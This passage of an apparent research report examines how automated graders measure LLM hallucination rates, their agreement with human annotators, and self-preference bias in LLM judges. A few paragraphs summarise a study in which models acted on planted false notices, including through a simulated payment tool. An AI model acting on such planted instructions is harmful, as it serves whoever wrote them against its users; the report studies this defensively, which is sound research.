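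FaithJudge still missed 74 of the 396 unwanted cases and flagged 27 of the 203 sound summaries. On these 599 summaries, its hallucination rate would be 58%, compared with 66% from the human labels. With more annotated examples, FaithJudge caught more hallucinations and flagged slightly more sound summaries, so its measured rate went up.

FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was closer to the human ranking than HHEM's. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order to the human labels, while Vectara's leaderboard, which uses HHEM, reversed 16. If the leaderboard ranked the models on all its articles rather than just the 75 difficult ones, some of those 16 reversals may come from the difference in articles rather than from HHEM.

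FaithJudge can grade a new model's summaries of existing articles without more annotation, but each new article needs its own human annotations. This makes it hard to replace articles that models may have seen in training.

### Separating new articles from a new grader

FaithJudge's results show how much the grader and the articles each matter. Tamber and colleagues had three models grade the same responses to 511 tasks, which included summaries, question answering and descriptions of businesses. The published counts give these hallucination rates:

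| Grader | Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses | o3-mini's responses | Llama 4 Maverick's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.1% | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| o3-mini | 10.2% | 12.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.9% | 18.4% | 21.5% |

Changing only the grader tripled o3-mini's measured hallucination rate, from 5.7% to 18.4%. This difference can't be seen in the graders' balanced accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash's balanced accuracy was within about two points of o3-mini's on each of the four groups of tasks, but Gemini flagged about half as many of o3-mini's responses as o3-mini itself did.

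The choice of articles can matter just as much. With o3-mini as the grader, GPT-4o hallucinated in 10% of its summaries of articles from RAGTruth, another annotated dataset, and in 40% of its summaries of FaithBench articles. The task was the same for both datasets, although FaithJudge used each dataset's own annotations as examples.

The history of Vectara's leaderboard is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* gives GPT-4's hallucination rate on an early version as 3%. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives it as 1.8% by the time GPT-5 was released. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* announced that the leaderboard had switched to a new version of its classifier in the meantime. The new classifier may explain the fall, but so may a different version of GPT-4, and neither source for these rates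 tests the two separately.

A much larger change came in late 2025, when Vectara rebuilt the leaderboard. It replaced 1,000 mostly short articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. It also rewrote the summarising prompt and used its commercial version of HHEM instead of the open one. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 1.4% on the old leaderboard and above 10% on the new one.

Vectara attributes the higher rates to the harder articles. Its results partly support this, since rates were higher for longer and more complex articles under the same new grader and prompt. But HHEM could also make more mistakes on such articles, which would produce the same pattern. Vectara could separate the two effects by running the new HHEM on the old summaries, but its announcement doesn't include that comparison. Without it, GPT-5's rise from 1.4% to over 10% doesn't show that the model became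 less reliable, because the two leaderboards aren't comparable.

### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test long answers in which the model must cite a source for every factual claim. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question, so every conversation contains three answers.

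Outside coding, the grader checks whether each claim's cited source exists and matches the details given, and then whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a claim cites the SimpleQA paper and describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim passes the first check because the paper exists, but it fails the second because SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

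The grader, GPT-5-mini with reasoning turned on, runs up to five rounds of searches, stopping early if it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, it can open whole web pages and PDFs. A separate program then selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text for the grader to read. If the grader still can't decide, a language model with its own web search takes over.

The two checks give very different results. These are the failure rates for claims in the research questions:

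| Tested model | Source check failed | Support check failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

A grader that only checked whether sources exist would give Claude Opus 4.5 with web search a hallucination rate of 7.0%, while HalluHard's grader gives it 29.6%. Web search makes it easier for a model to find a real paper, but the model may still attribute something to the paper that isn't in it. Fan and colleagues suggest that these misattributions occur partly because the tested models often can't open PDFs.

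The grader counts a claim as unsupported if the source supports only part of it, and a citation with a wrong detail fails the first check. The grader rejected one citation of a real article because it gave the last page as 644 instead of 645, although a human annotator accepted it. HalluHard's rates therefore include some true statements with imperfect citations, as well as false statements.

Other rules lower the rate. The extractor skips hedged statements and claims without a citation, so the grader doesn't check them even if they are false. If a technical problem prevents the grader from opening a source, the claim doesn't count as a hallucination. The grader checks five random claims per response, so long responses don't affect the rate more than short ones.

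HalluHard's headline figure, about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, is an average across four subjects. But in coding, the grader judges whole responses and fails any that contain an invented package, function or installation command, so the average mixes three per-claim rates with one per-response rate. This hardly matters for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored between 29% and 33% in every subject. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search averaged 38.2%, but would average 45.7% without coding.

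### How well HalluHard's grader matched people

Two postgraduate students extracted and checked the claims in ten responses to research questions, more than 120 claims in total. This took them around ten hours. Fan and colleagues compared three automated graders with the labels on which the students agreed:

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
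|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's grader did best on the second check, but it beat the OpenAI model by only three or four claims, too few to show that it is more accurate. It does cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. In half the cases where HalluHard's grader was right and SAFE was wrong about whether a claim was supported, SAFE had too little text to judge from. The other half depended on how closely a claim's wording had to match the source, which was also the main reason the two students disagreed.

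In this test, the extractor found every claim that both students had found, plus seven valid ones that at least one student had missed. It extracted only one claim it shouldn't have.

Fan and colleagues also had a person review 100 of the grader's verdicts on legal claims. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the verdicts on sources and 86% of those on support. These figures may be slightly too high, because the reviewer was judging the grader's decisions instead of labelling the claims from scratch. They did no similar check for medical guidelines or coding.

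The disagreements, on 12% to 14% of claims, probably partly cancel out, since Fan and colleagues found mistakes in both directions. In one case, the grader flagged a claim about a psychology book because its sample classroom questions weren't in the book, while the human labeler accepted them as a fair application of the book's ideas. In another, the grader passed a claim about a trademark ruling, but the human reviewer considered the claim broader than the ruling. Without separate counts of the two kinds of mistake, it is unclear whether HalluHard's rates are too high or too low.

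### OpenAI's factuality grader

OpenAI's system cards measure hallucinations on prompts from ChatGPT users as well as on public benchmarks. For the GPT-5 chart above, OpenAI used prompts representative of real conversations and an unnamed grader with web access. People independently judged claims that the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, and concluded that it was suitable for measuring hallucinations.

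This is weak evidence for the exact rates. The grader found 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims incorrect. If the grader and the people had each rejected that share of the sample at random, they would have agreed on about 78% of the claims. The sample may have contained a higher proportion of errors, which would make 75% agreement more impressive, but the card doesn't give its composition or size. The check also covered only the claims that the grader extracted, so it can't reveal the ones it missed. OpenAI may be right that its grader finds errors people overlook, since a person can easily miss a wrong date in a long answer. A second, more careful human check of all the disputed claims would have tested that better than an informal inspection, and the card doesn't report how many of the disputes the grader got right.

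The grader's mistakes matter less when comparing models. GPT-5 Thinking's error rate per claim was 65% lower than o3's, and a grader that made similar mistakes on both models' answers would be unlikely to create a gap that large.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes much the same method, with realistic prompts, a grader with web access, and rates per claim and per response. It adds results for five subjects, including law and finance. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate with browsing was below 1% in all five. The section on hallucinations doesn't report a new human check. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI warns that the models that detected the errors "may make errors themselves".

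However, some part of the measurement seems to have changed. According to the news site Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 card lists error rates for GPT-5 Thinking of 1.1% per claim and 7.3% per response. The August card listed 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine's figures are right, the rate per claim fell by three-quarters while the rate per response rose by half. Splitting responses into more claims would explain part of this. If responses still had about 7.5 claims each, as in August, nearly every incorrect claim would have to be a major error in a separate response. With more claims per response, some of the errors could be minor. OpenAI could also have used different prompts, a different grader or a newer version of GPT-5 Thinking, since its cards compare new models with the latest versions of old ones.

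For GPT-5.5, OpenAI explicitly changed the prompts to conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. It says these conversations don't represent ordinary use. The section on this test, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", describes neither the grader nor any human check. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has a section with the same title.

Testing on flagged conversations makes sense if the aim is to fix errors that bother users, and it gives more errors to study. But error rates will be higher than on ordinary prompts, and the comparison between models may be slightly unfair. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that a new model should have a small advantage on cases chosen because an older one failed. A model doesn't make the same mistakes every time it answers a question, so some of the flagged errors were partly bad luck. A new model with the same overall accuracy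 would avoid some of them and make others on prompts that aren't in the test.

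## How closely do automated graders agree with human annotators?

On short factual answers, a good grader agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Agreement falls when the labels require judgement. Even when a grader agrees with people on 96% of answers, the hallucination rate it measures can be nearly twice the true rate or only a fifth of it.

### Short answers with a reference

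Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, needed thousands of labelled answers to train programs that detect hallucinations from signs of uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer. To check its work, two members of the team marked 400 of the answers without seeing Gemini's verdicts. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each pair of markers, with 80 answers per dataset:

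| Dataset | The two people | Gemini and the first person | Gemini and the second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath (maths) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| OpenR1-Math (maths) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All 400 answers | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

According to the published percentages, the two people disagreed on 10 of the 400 answers, while Gemini disagreed with the first person on 5 and with the second on 15. Because there were only two labels, Gemini had to agree with one of the people whenever they disagreed. The three totals are therefore possible only if Gemini agreed with the first person on all 10 of those answers and disagreed with both people on another 5.

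Six of the ten disagreements between the two human annotators were on HotpotQA. Chauhan and colleagues blame ambiguous reference answers rather than the grader. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the second annotator had made more mistakes. Either way, the 0.82 on HotpotQA is weak evidence against Gemini, which contradicted both annotators on only one of the 80 answers.

The five answers on which Gemini disagreed with all the human annotators are the most likely grader errors. Two were on SimpleQA, where the annotators always agreed with each other. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the grader adds no more noise than human disagreement does. This is true across all 400 answers but not on SimpleQA alone, though two answers are too few to support a firm conclusion. The annotators also checked only short answers, while Gemini graded nearly 19,000 longer-form claims about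 rivers and edible mushrooms for each tested model as well.

The grader and both annotators saw the reference answer, so their agreement can't show whether it was right. OpenAI's quality check of SimpleQA tested this by having a third person answer questions from scratch. That person's answers failed to match the reference 5.6% of the time. OpenAI attributes half of these mismatches to the questions themselves and estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty. This hardly matters for GPT-4o, which got about 60% of the questions wrong. But if a model got only 5% wrong, faulty questions could account for more than half of its apparent hallucinations, even if a grader and two annotators agreed on every label.

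### Answers that need judgement

Legal answers are harder to label, even for lawyers. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) adapted 100 legal problems from Reddit posts and asked three language models about each one as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Each model had to cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers on the team looked up the provisions and labelled each summary as accurate, a minor hallucination or a major hallucination.

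A summary counted as a minor hallucination if it was accurate in "most essential respects". For example, one model correctly stated that a Californian landlord must return a deposit within 21 days, but cited the paragraph before the right one. Anything worse was a major hallucination, as when a model cited a provision for arrest warrants in Sydney that concerns applications to the Supreme Court over revoked parole orders. Both lawyers labelled 201 of the summaries, with a kappa of 0.66. The study didn't use an automated grader, so this figure only shows how far two qualified people can differ.

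Disagreement between people limits how well a grader can appear to do, but the limit is higher than their own kappa. Suppose that half of the answers are hallucinated and each lawyer mislabels 10% of them, independently of the other. The lawyers agree when both are right (81% of the time) or both are wrong (1%), which gives a kappa of 0.64. A perfect grader would agree with each lawyer on 90% of the answers, a kappa of 0.80. Under these assumptions:

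kappa of a perfect grader with one person = √(kappa between the two people)

If two annotators have a kappa of 0.66, a perfect grader would therefore score at most about 0.81 against one annotator's labels. This is only a rough guide for the legal study, which had three labels, but it explains how a grader can agree with one annotator more closely than two annotators agree with each other. It also means that readers can't tell from a kappa of 0.8 whether the remaining errors are the grader's or the annotator's. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators had a kappa of 0.81, so even a perfect grader might have scored only about 0.90 against their labels.

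Some disagreement arises because annotators have to make finer distinctions than the final rate needs. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models are susceptible to misinformation, two annotators labelled the same 60 generated texts as true, unverifiable, misleading or false. Their kappa was only 0.15, but every disagreement was between "true" and "unverifiable", and they agreed completely on which texts were problematic. The low kappa would matter for a hallucination benchmark only if unverifiable statements counted as hallucinations.

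In a study by Kanaan and colleagues, two people graded 60 replies on a three-point scale for how far a model had acted on a false notice. They gave the same grade to 70% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.54. Only two of their 18 disagreements were about whether the model had acted at all, and on that yes-or-no question their kappa was 0.93. The researchers therefore used only the yes-or-no question to test their hypothesis.

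### A lenient grader in a small experiment

The replies came from an experiment on whether a warning protects models from misinformation. Two models each received 20 false notices that asked the reader to do something, once without a warning and once after a warning that explained how such notices mislead people. Human graders judged that the models acted on the notice in 32 of 40 replies without the warning and in 21 of 40 with it.

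An automated grader assessed the replies before any person did. Kanaan and colleagues repeated their main analysis with each set of grades. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a model acted when it didn't have the warning, divided by the odds when it did, so 1 would mean that the warning made no difference. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the warning did nothing, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.

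| Grades used | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators, with a third person settling disputes | 3.97 | 0.008 |
| First annotator | 3.50 | 0.016 |
| Second annotator | 3.09 | 0.029 |
| Automated pass | 2.38 | 0.116 |

The automated pass was the most lenient of the four and the only one that gave a non-significant result. A researcher who relied on it might have concluded that the warning didn't work.

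Very few labels can cause this. If a grader had missed three of the 32 harmful replies in the group without a warning, the odds ratio from the raw counts would have dropped from 3.6 to 2.4. The four results also point in the same direction, and 2.38 is not far from the second annotator's 3.09, so the difference in significance makes the grades look more different than they are. The experiment measured whether models acted on false notices, not whether they hallucinated, and Kanaan and colleagues had used the automated pass only to try out the method. The experiment shows how a lenient grader can affect the results of a small study, but it doesn't measure how lenient hallucination graders are.

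A related experiment in the same paper, in which models could use simulated tools such as one for sending payments, had the opposite outcome. A program counted a reply as harmful if the model made a particular tool call. Three people reviewed 48 of the trials and were unanimous on 45, but the program matched them on only about two-thirds. For example, it missed harm done through a different tool. Even so, correcting for its errors only reduced the difference in harmful actions between two kinds of warning from 21 percentage points to 19.5. A grader can be wrong about many cases and still measure a difference well if its errors affect both sides about equally.

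### Why high agreement can hide a wrong rate

Suppose human annotators label 50 of 1,000 answers as hallucinated. A grader misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 30 sound answers. It agrees with the human labels on 960 answers, or 96%, and its kappa is about 0.65. But it flags 70 answers in total, so it reports a hallucination rate of 7% instead of 5%.

The rate depends on how the 40 errors divide between the two kinds:

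| Hallucinations missed | Sound answers flagged | Agreement | Kappa | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 96% | 0.32 | 1% |
| 20 | 20 | 96% | 0.58 | 5% |
| 10 | 30 | 96% | 0.65 | 7% |
| 0 | 40 | 96% | 0.69 | 9% |

All four graders agree with the human annotators equally often, but the hallucination rates they produce range from 1% to 9%. A higher kappa doesn't mean a more accurate rate either. The grader with the highest kappa overstates the rate by 80%, while the one with the second-lowest kappa gets it exactly right. At the same level of agreement, kappa is higher for graders that catch more of the rare hallucinations. That is useful for finding them, but the rate is right only when misses and false flags are equal in number. Readers therefore need both counts to judge a published rate, but many validation studies publish only agreement or kappa.

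Real graders can be much better at recognising correct output than at catching errors. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then had each model judge all the feedback. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. In this report's terms, their false positive rate was below 4% and their false negative rate was above 75%.

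These error rates come from judging feedback on code, so they may not apply to a benchmark like SimpleQA, where the grader compares a short answer with a reference. But they show how a lenient grader can pass a validation test. Suppose a grader has a false positive rate of exactly 4% and a false negative rate of 75%. If 10% of a model's answers are hallucinated, the grader agrees with people on 89% of all answers and reports a hallucination rate of 6.1%. If 40% are hallucinated, agreement drops to 68% and the grader reports 12.4%. The grader misses the same share of hallucinations in both cases, but agreement is higher in the first because there are fewer to miss. Someone who tested the grader only on the first model's answers might think it reliable, then use it to score the second, whose true rate is more than three times what the grader reports.

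Kappa also depends on which answers are checked. Chauhan and colleagues chose equal numbers of answers that Gemini had marked correct and incorrect. With an even split, 97.5% agreement gives a kappa of 0.95. If only 7% of the answers were hallucinated, the same agreement would give a kappa of about 0.81, so their figures are not directly comparable with kappas from samples in which hallucinations are rare.

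The even split between passed and flagged answers also means that some grading errors affect the estimated hallucination rate more than others. On HotpotQA, Gemini marked 93% of answers from both tested models correct, for a measured hallucination rate of 7%. In the human check, 40 passed answers represent that 93%, and 40 flagged answers represent the other 7%. Gemini disagreed with both annotators on one HotpotQA answer. If it wrongly passed that answer, it would miss an estimated 23 hallucinations in every 1,000 answers, and the true rate would be about 9.3%. If it wrongly flagged the answer, the true rate would be about 6.8%. Chauhan and colleagues don't report which error Gemini made, and kappa is the same in both cases.

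### Are the human labels right?

Human labels can also be wrong, so some of the disagreements counted against graders so far may be the annotators' mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to find labels in existing datasets that might be wrong, and estimates that between 6% and 21% of the labels are errors. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, people had made a mistake in over two-thirds of the cases. In the rest, up to a third, the human label was not an error, so a grader's confidence isn't enough reason to overrule a person. Correcting the errors improved the models' measured performance by up to 15%.

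In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations in news summaries that people had already labelled, 235 from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary against its article. The models had to explain their judgement and quote an unsupported phrase if they found one. The researchers counted a case as disputed unless both models agreed with the original label.

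Two of the researchers then reviewed all 41 disputed cases from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval. They first worked separately, agreeing on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases, and then discussed the rest. They sided with a model against the original label in 100 of the 141 cases.

Relabelling raised the proportion of summaries marked as hallucinated from 51.9% to 56.2% on QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% on SummEval. The SummEval figure reflects only the 100 reviewed cases, in which 56 labels changed to "hallucinated" and 22 changed the other way. If the 142 unreviewed cases followed the same pattern, the rate would be about 23.5%. The original annotators would then have missed more than a third of the hallucinations, and a grader that caught them would have been wrongly charged with false positives. OpenAI similarly believed that its web-searching grader found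 more real errors than people did.

### Did the models' explanations sway the reviewers?

The reviewers saw the original label and both models' explanations before deciding, so the models may have persuaded them. The published results allow a partial test. The percentages convert into these counts, with the two datasets combined:

| The models' verdicts | Original label | Cases | Reviewers chose "hallucinated" |
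|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged the summary | Not hallucinated | 44 | 43 (98%) |
| One flagged it | Not hallucinated | 34 | 29 (85%) |
| One flagged it | Hallucinated | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Neither flagged it | Hallucinated | 40 | 13 (33%) |

When both models found no hallucination in a summary that the original annotators had labelled hallucinated, the reviewers overruled the models in a third of the cases. When only one model found no hallucination in such a summary, the reviewers agreed with that model in only one of 23 cases.

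The reviewers may have been swayed by quoted phrases that came with an explanation of what was wrong with them. In 101 cases at least one model had quoted such a phrase, and the reviewers chose "hallucinated" in 94 of them, almost regardless of the original label. Most of the quoted phrases may really have been unsupported, with the original annotators having overlooked some of them. Or the reviewers may have found a specific objection hard to dismiss, whereas a model that finds nothing wrong has no phrase to quote. Atasoy and colleagues suggest that the explanations and quotations can influence reviewers.

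A control group that reviewed the same summaries without the models' output would help to separate these explanations. It would also help to attach made-up accusations to some sound summaries and count how many of these the reviewers accepted. Kanaan and colleagues used a similar safeguard. They hid ten replies on which their first two annotators had agreed among the disputed ones they gave to a third, and the third annotator's grades matched on all ten.

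The method also favours the models in how it settled disagreements. If the reviewers still disagreed after their discussion, a majority vote that included both models decided the label. When the models gave the same label, only one reviewer had to agree for it to become the final label. Atasoy and colleagues don't report how many cases went to a vote.

The team reviewed only cases where at least one model disagreed with the original label. On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%, but this kind of review could not have lowered their average accuracy. If both models disagreed with the original label, changing it made both of them right. If only one disagreed, changing the label helped that model and hurt the other by the same amount. Errors that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data and counted as correct answers.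 A fair estimate would also require reviewing a random sample of the undisputed cases.

The study therefore gives good reason to doubt some of the original labels, particularly where both models quoted an unsupported phrase. It is weaker evidence of how accurate the models are.

### When more than one label is defensible

Some disagreements between raters have no single right answer. If an article reports that a company "cut 500 jobs" and a summary says it "fired 500 people", one careful reader might accept the summary and another might object that some staff could have left voluntarily. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give an item more than one label because the instructions allow more than one interpretation.

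Most validation studies use forced choice, in which each annotator must pick a single label. This does not record whether the annotator thought the other label was wrong or just slightly less suitable. An automated grader that picks the other label is marked wrong, even if the annotator would have accepted its answer.

Forcing annotators to pick one label for ambiguous summaries can lead an evaluator to choose the worse of two graders. Suppose that 80 of 100 summaries are clear-cut and the other 20 could reasonably get either label, but annotators who must choose label all 20 as hallucinated. Grader A also labels all 20 as hallucinated but gets eight of the clear-cut summaries wrong. Grader B gets every clear-cut summary right but labels all 20 ambiguous ones as not hallucinated. A agrees with the annotators on 92% of the summaries and B on only 80%, so the evaluator picks A. If either label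 were accepted for the ambiguous summaries, A would score 92% and B 100%.

The hallucination rate is also indeterminate in this example. If ten of the clear summaries are hallucinated, any rate from 10% to 30% is defensible, depending on how the ambiguous ones count. FaithBench avoided some of this problem by giving annotators a "questionable" label. Rates can differ widely when a prompt lacks clear rules. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 applied Valjakka and colleagues' short faithfulness prompt so differently that their rates were 45 points apart.

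Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They compared the judge chosen by forced-choice agreement with the one chosen by their own method, which lets raters select every label they consider reasonable. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse. Performance was measured by how well a judge matched people's decisions about which outputs to filter out, or by how accurately it estimated the number of outputs with some property, which is the same problem as estimating a hallucination rate.

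The 31% gap is the largest the researchers found, not a typical one. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second label, and they tried a range of values. The gap is small when people would rarely have accepted a second label, or when people and judges resolve ambiguous cases the same way.

The simplest remedy is to write a rule for ambiguous cases, or add a "maybe" label, before anyone starts labelling. If that isn't possible, people can mark all the labels they would accept. An evaluator who already has forced-choice labels doesn't need to redo them all, because in the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items worked almost as well as having full information about every item.

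## Do graders favour answers from their own model family?

Many graders favour answers from their own model family when choosing the better of two texts, typically by a few percentage points. Far fewer studies have tested whether graders also find fewer hallucinations in their own family's answers. In those studies, the effect looks smaller and less consistent.

### Three reasons to pass an answer

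Suppose model A writes an answer, grader A passes it and grader B flags it. Grader A is the same model as the one that wrote the answer, working from a grading prompt. There are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Is the answer false? | Would grader A pass the same answer from another model? |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A favours its own text | Yes | No |
| Grader A makes the same factual mistake as the tested model | Yes | Yes |
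| Grader A is right and grader B is wrong | No | Yes |

Only the first explanation is self-preference in the strict sense, though the second can look identical. A model that wrongly learned in training that the River Yarra flows through Brisbane will give that answer when tested. If it later grades the question without a reference answer, it will accept "Brisbane" from any model. The family's measured hallucination rate is too low under the first two explanations and correct under the third.

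Researchers can't tell from the grades alone which explanation applies, because grader A's judgement is in doubt and a third model may have learned the same mistake. They can use human labels or a human-checked answer key to find out whether the answer was false. If it was, they can put the same claim in another model's words and grade it again to tell the first explanation from the second.

### Two graders and two tested models

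A simple test has two models grade each other's answers as well as their own. In this example, the figures are the share of answers that each grader flags:

| | A's answers | B's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 15% | 21% | −6 points |
| Grader B | 18% | 16% | +2 points |

Grader A's row alone proves little, since model A may simply hallucinate less. The first column alone is no better, since grader A may be lenient towards everyone. Subtracting one difference from the other gives the interaction:

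(15 − 21) − (18 − 16) = −8 points

This removes the effect of the graders' overall strictness. If grader A flagged five points more of each model's answers, both its figures would rise and its difference would still be −6. It also removes the effect of the models' average quality, because five more points of hallucinations in B's answers would change both differences by the same amount. The remaining effects are specific to a pairing of grader and tested model, and include self-preference and shared mistakes.

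The interaction doesn't show which grader is at fault. If people found hallucinations in 15% of A's answers and 21% of B's, grader A's rates would be right and grader B would account for the whole −8-point interaction. If people found 18% and 16%, grader B's rates would be right and grader A would account for it.

An interaction can also arise because one grader is less accurate than the other. A grader multiplies the true gap between two models by (1 − FNR − FPR), as the identity in the first section shows. If model A's true rate is 10 points lower than B's, a perfect grader A measures a gap of −10. A poor grader B with a factor of 0.5 measures −5, so the interaction is −5 without any favouritism. This can't explain the −8 in the table, because the two graders there rank the models in opposite orders, and shrinking a gap doesn't change which model has the higher rate.

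### Recognising one's own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections, then judged the summaries. In the main test, they chose which of two summaries they preferred and did not check for hallucinations.

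In another form of the interaction test, the two graders' average probabilities of choosing their own summaries added up to more than 1 for every pair. Without self-preference, they should add up to exactly 1. For example, if both graders preferred the first grader's summaries 60% of the time, the second would choose its own 40% of the time.

GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues say this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary that carried their own name, but on the other the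 swap made no clear difference.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. Hiding which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, but even Qwen ranked them higher than the other graders did.

### When the preference is justified

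A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that the usual measure, the difference between a grader's scores for its own answers and its scores for other models' answers, does not separate self-preference from answer quality.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated bias from real differences in quality by using maths problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice factual questions with known answers. The graders compared two responses at a time. When only one of two maths solutions was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its own was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on factual questions. More accurate models were wrong less often, but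 when they were wrong, they generally chose their own answer more often. Graders made this mistake less often when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

That 73% may not be self-preference, because a model that got a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it badly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 35.3% of being the better one, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Qwen2.5-7B rated its own inferior answers lower than other models'.

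Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the graders' uncertainty on hard questions, and half the results lost statistical significance. But on open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points, about half the original figure.

The control answers were also inferior, but not necessarily in the same way. A grader may find its own wrong answer more convincing because it makes the same mistake again when judging, so some of the remaining preference could come from repeated mistakes rather than authorship. Comparing identical wrong answers from different models would separate the two causes.

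*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own responses and to those of related models, even after accounting for quality with expert human ratings of more than 5,000 responses. The scores measured quality, so they don't show how many hallucinations either model would miss.

### Preference for the whole family

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested family preference separately from self-preference. Graders from four families compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, but no grader judged its own text. Each family received more support from its own grader than from the other three, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma.

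Comparing each grader's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading. Qwen would have appeared to favour its own family by 16 points and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen wrote the strongest responses and Yi the weakest.

As a further check on quality, two people chose the better response in 400 pairs and agreed on 266. Accounting for their choices didn't reduce the family effect. But their kappa was only 0.48, so the labels may have missed smaller differences in quality.

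Each grader also predicted its own family's text better, giving each token about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' text. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the effect, but if it does, that would explain why hiding names makes so little difference.

Other results are mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compared different graders' preferences for the same family. Gemma and Llama favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that individual graders gave their own families lower failure rates. Its graders judged whether responses failed, which is closer to hallucination grading than picking a preferred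 answer is. But it compared each grader's failure rates for different families, and the same comparison would have made Yi look unbiased.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

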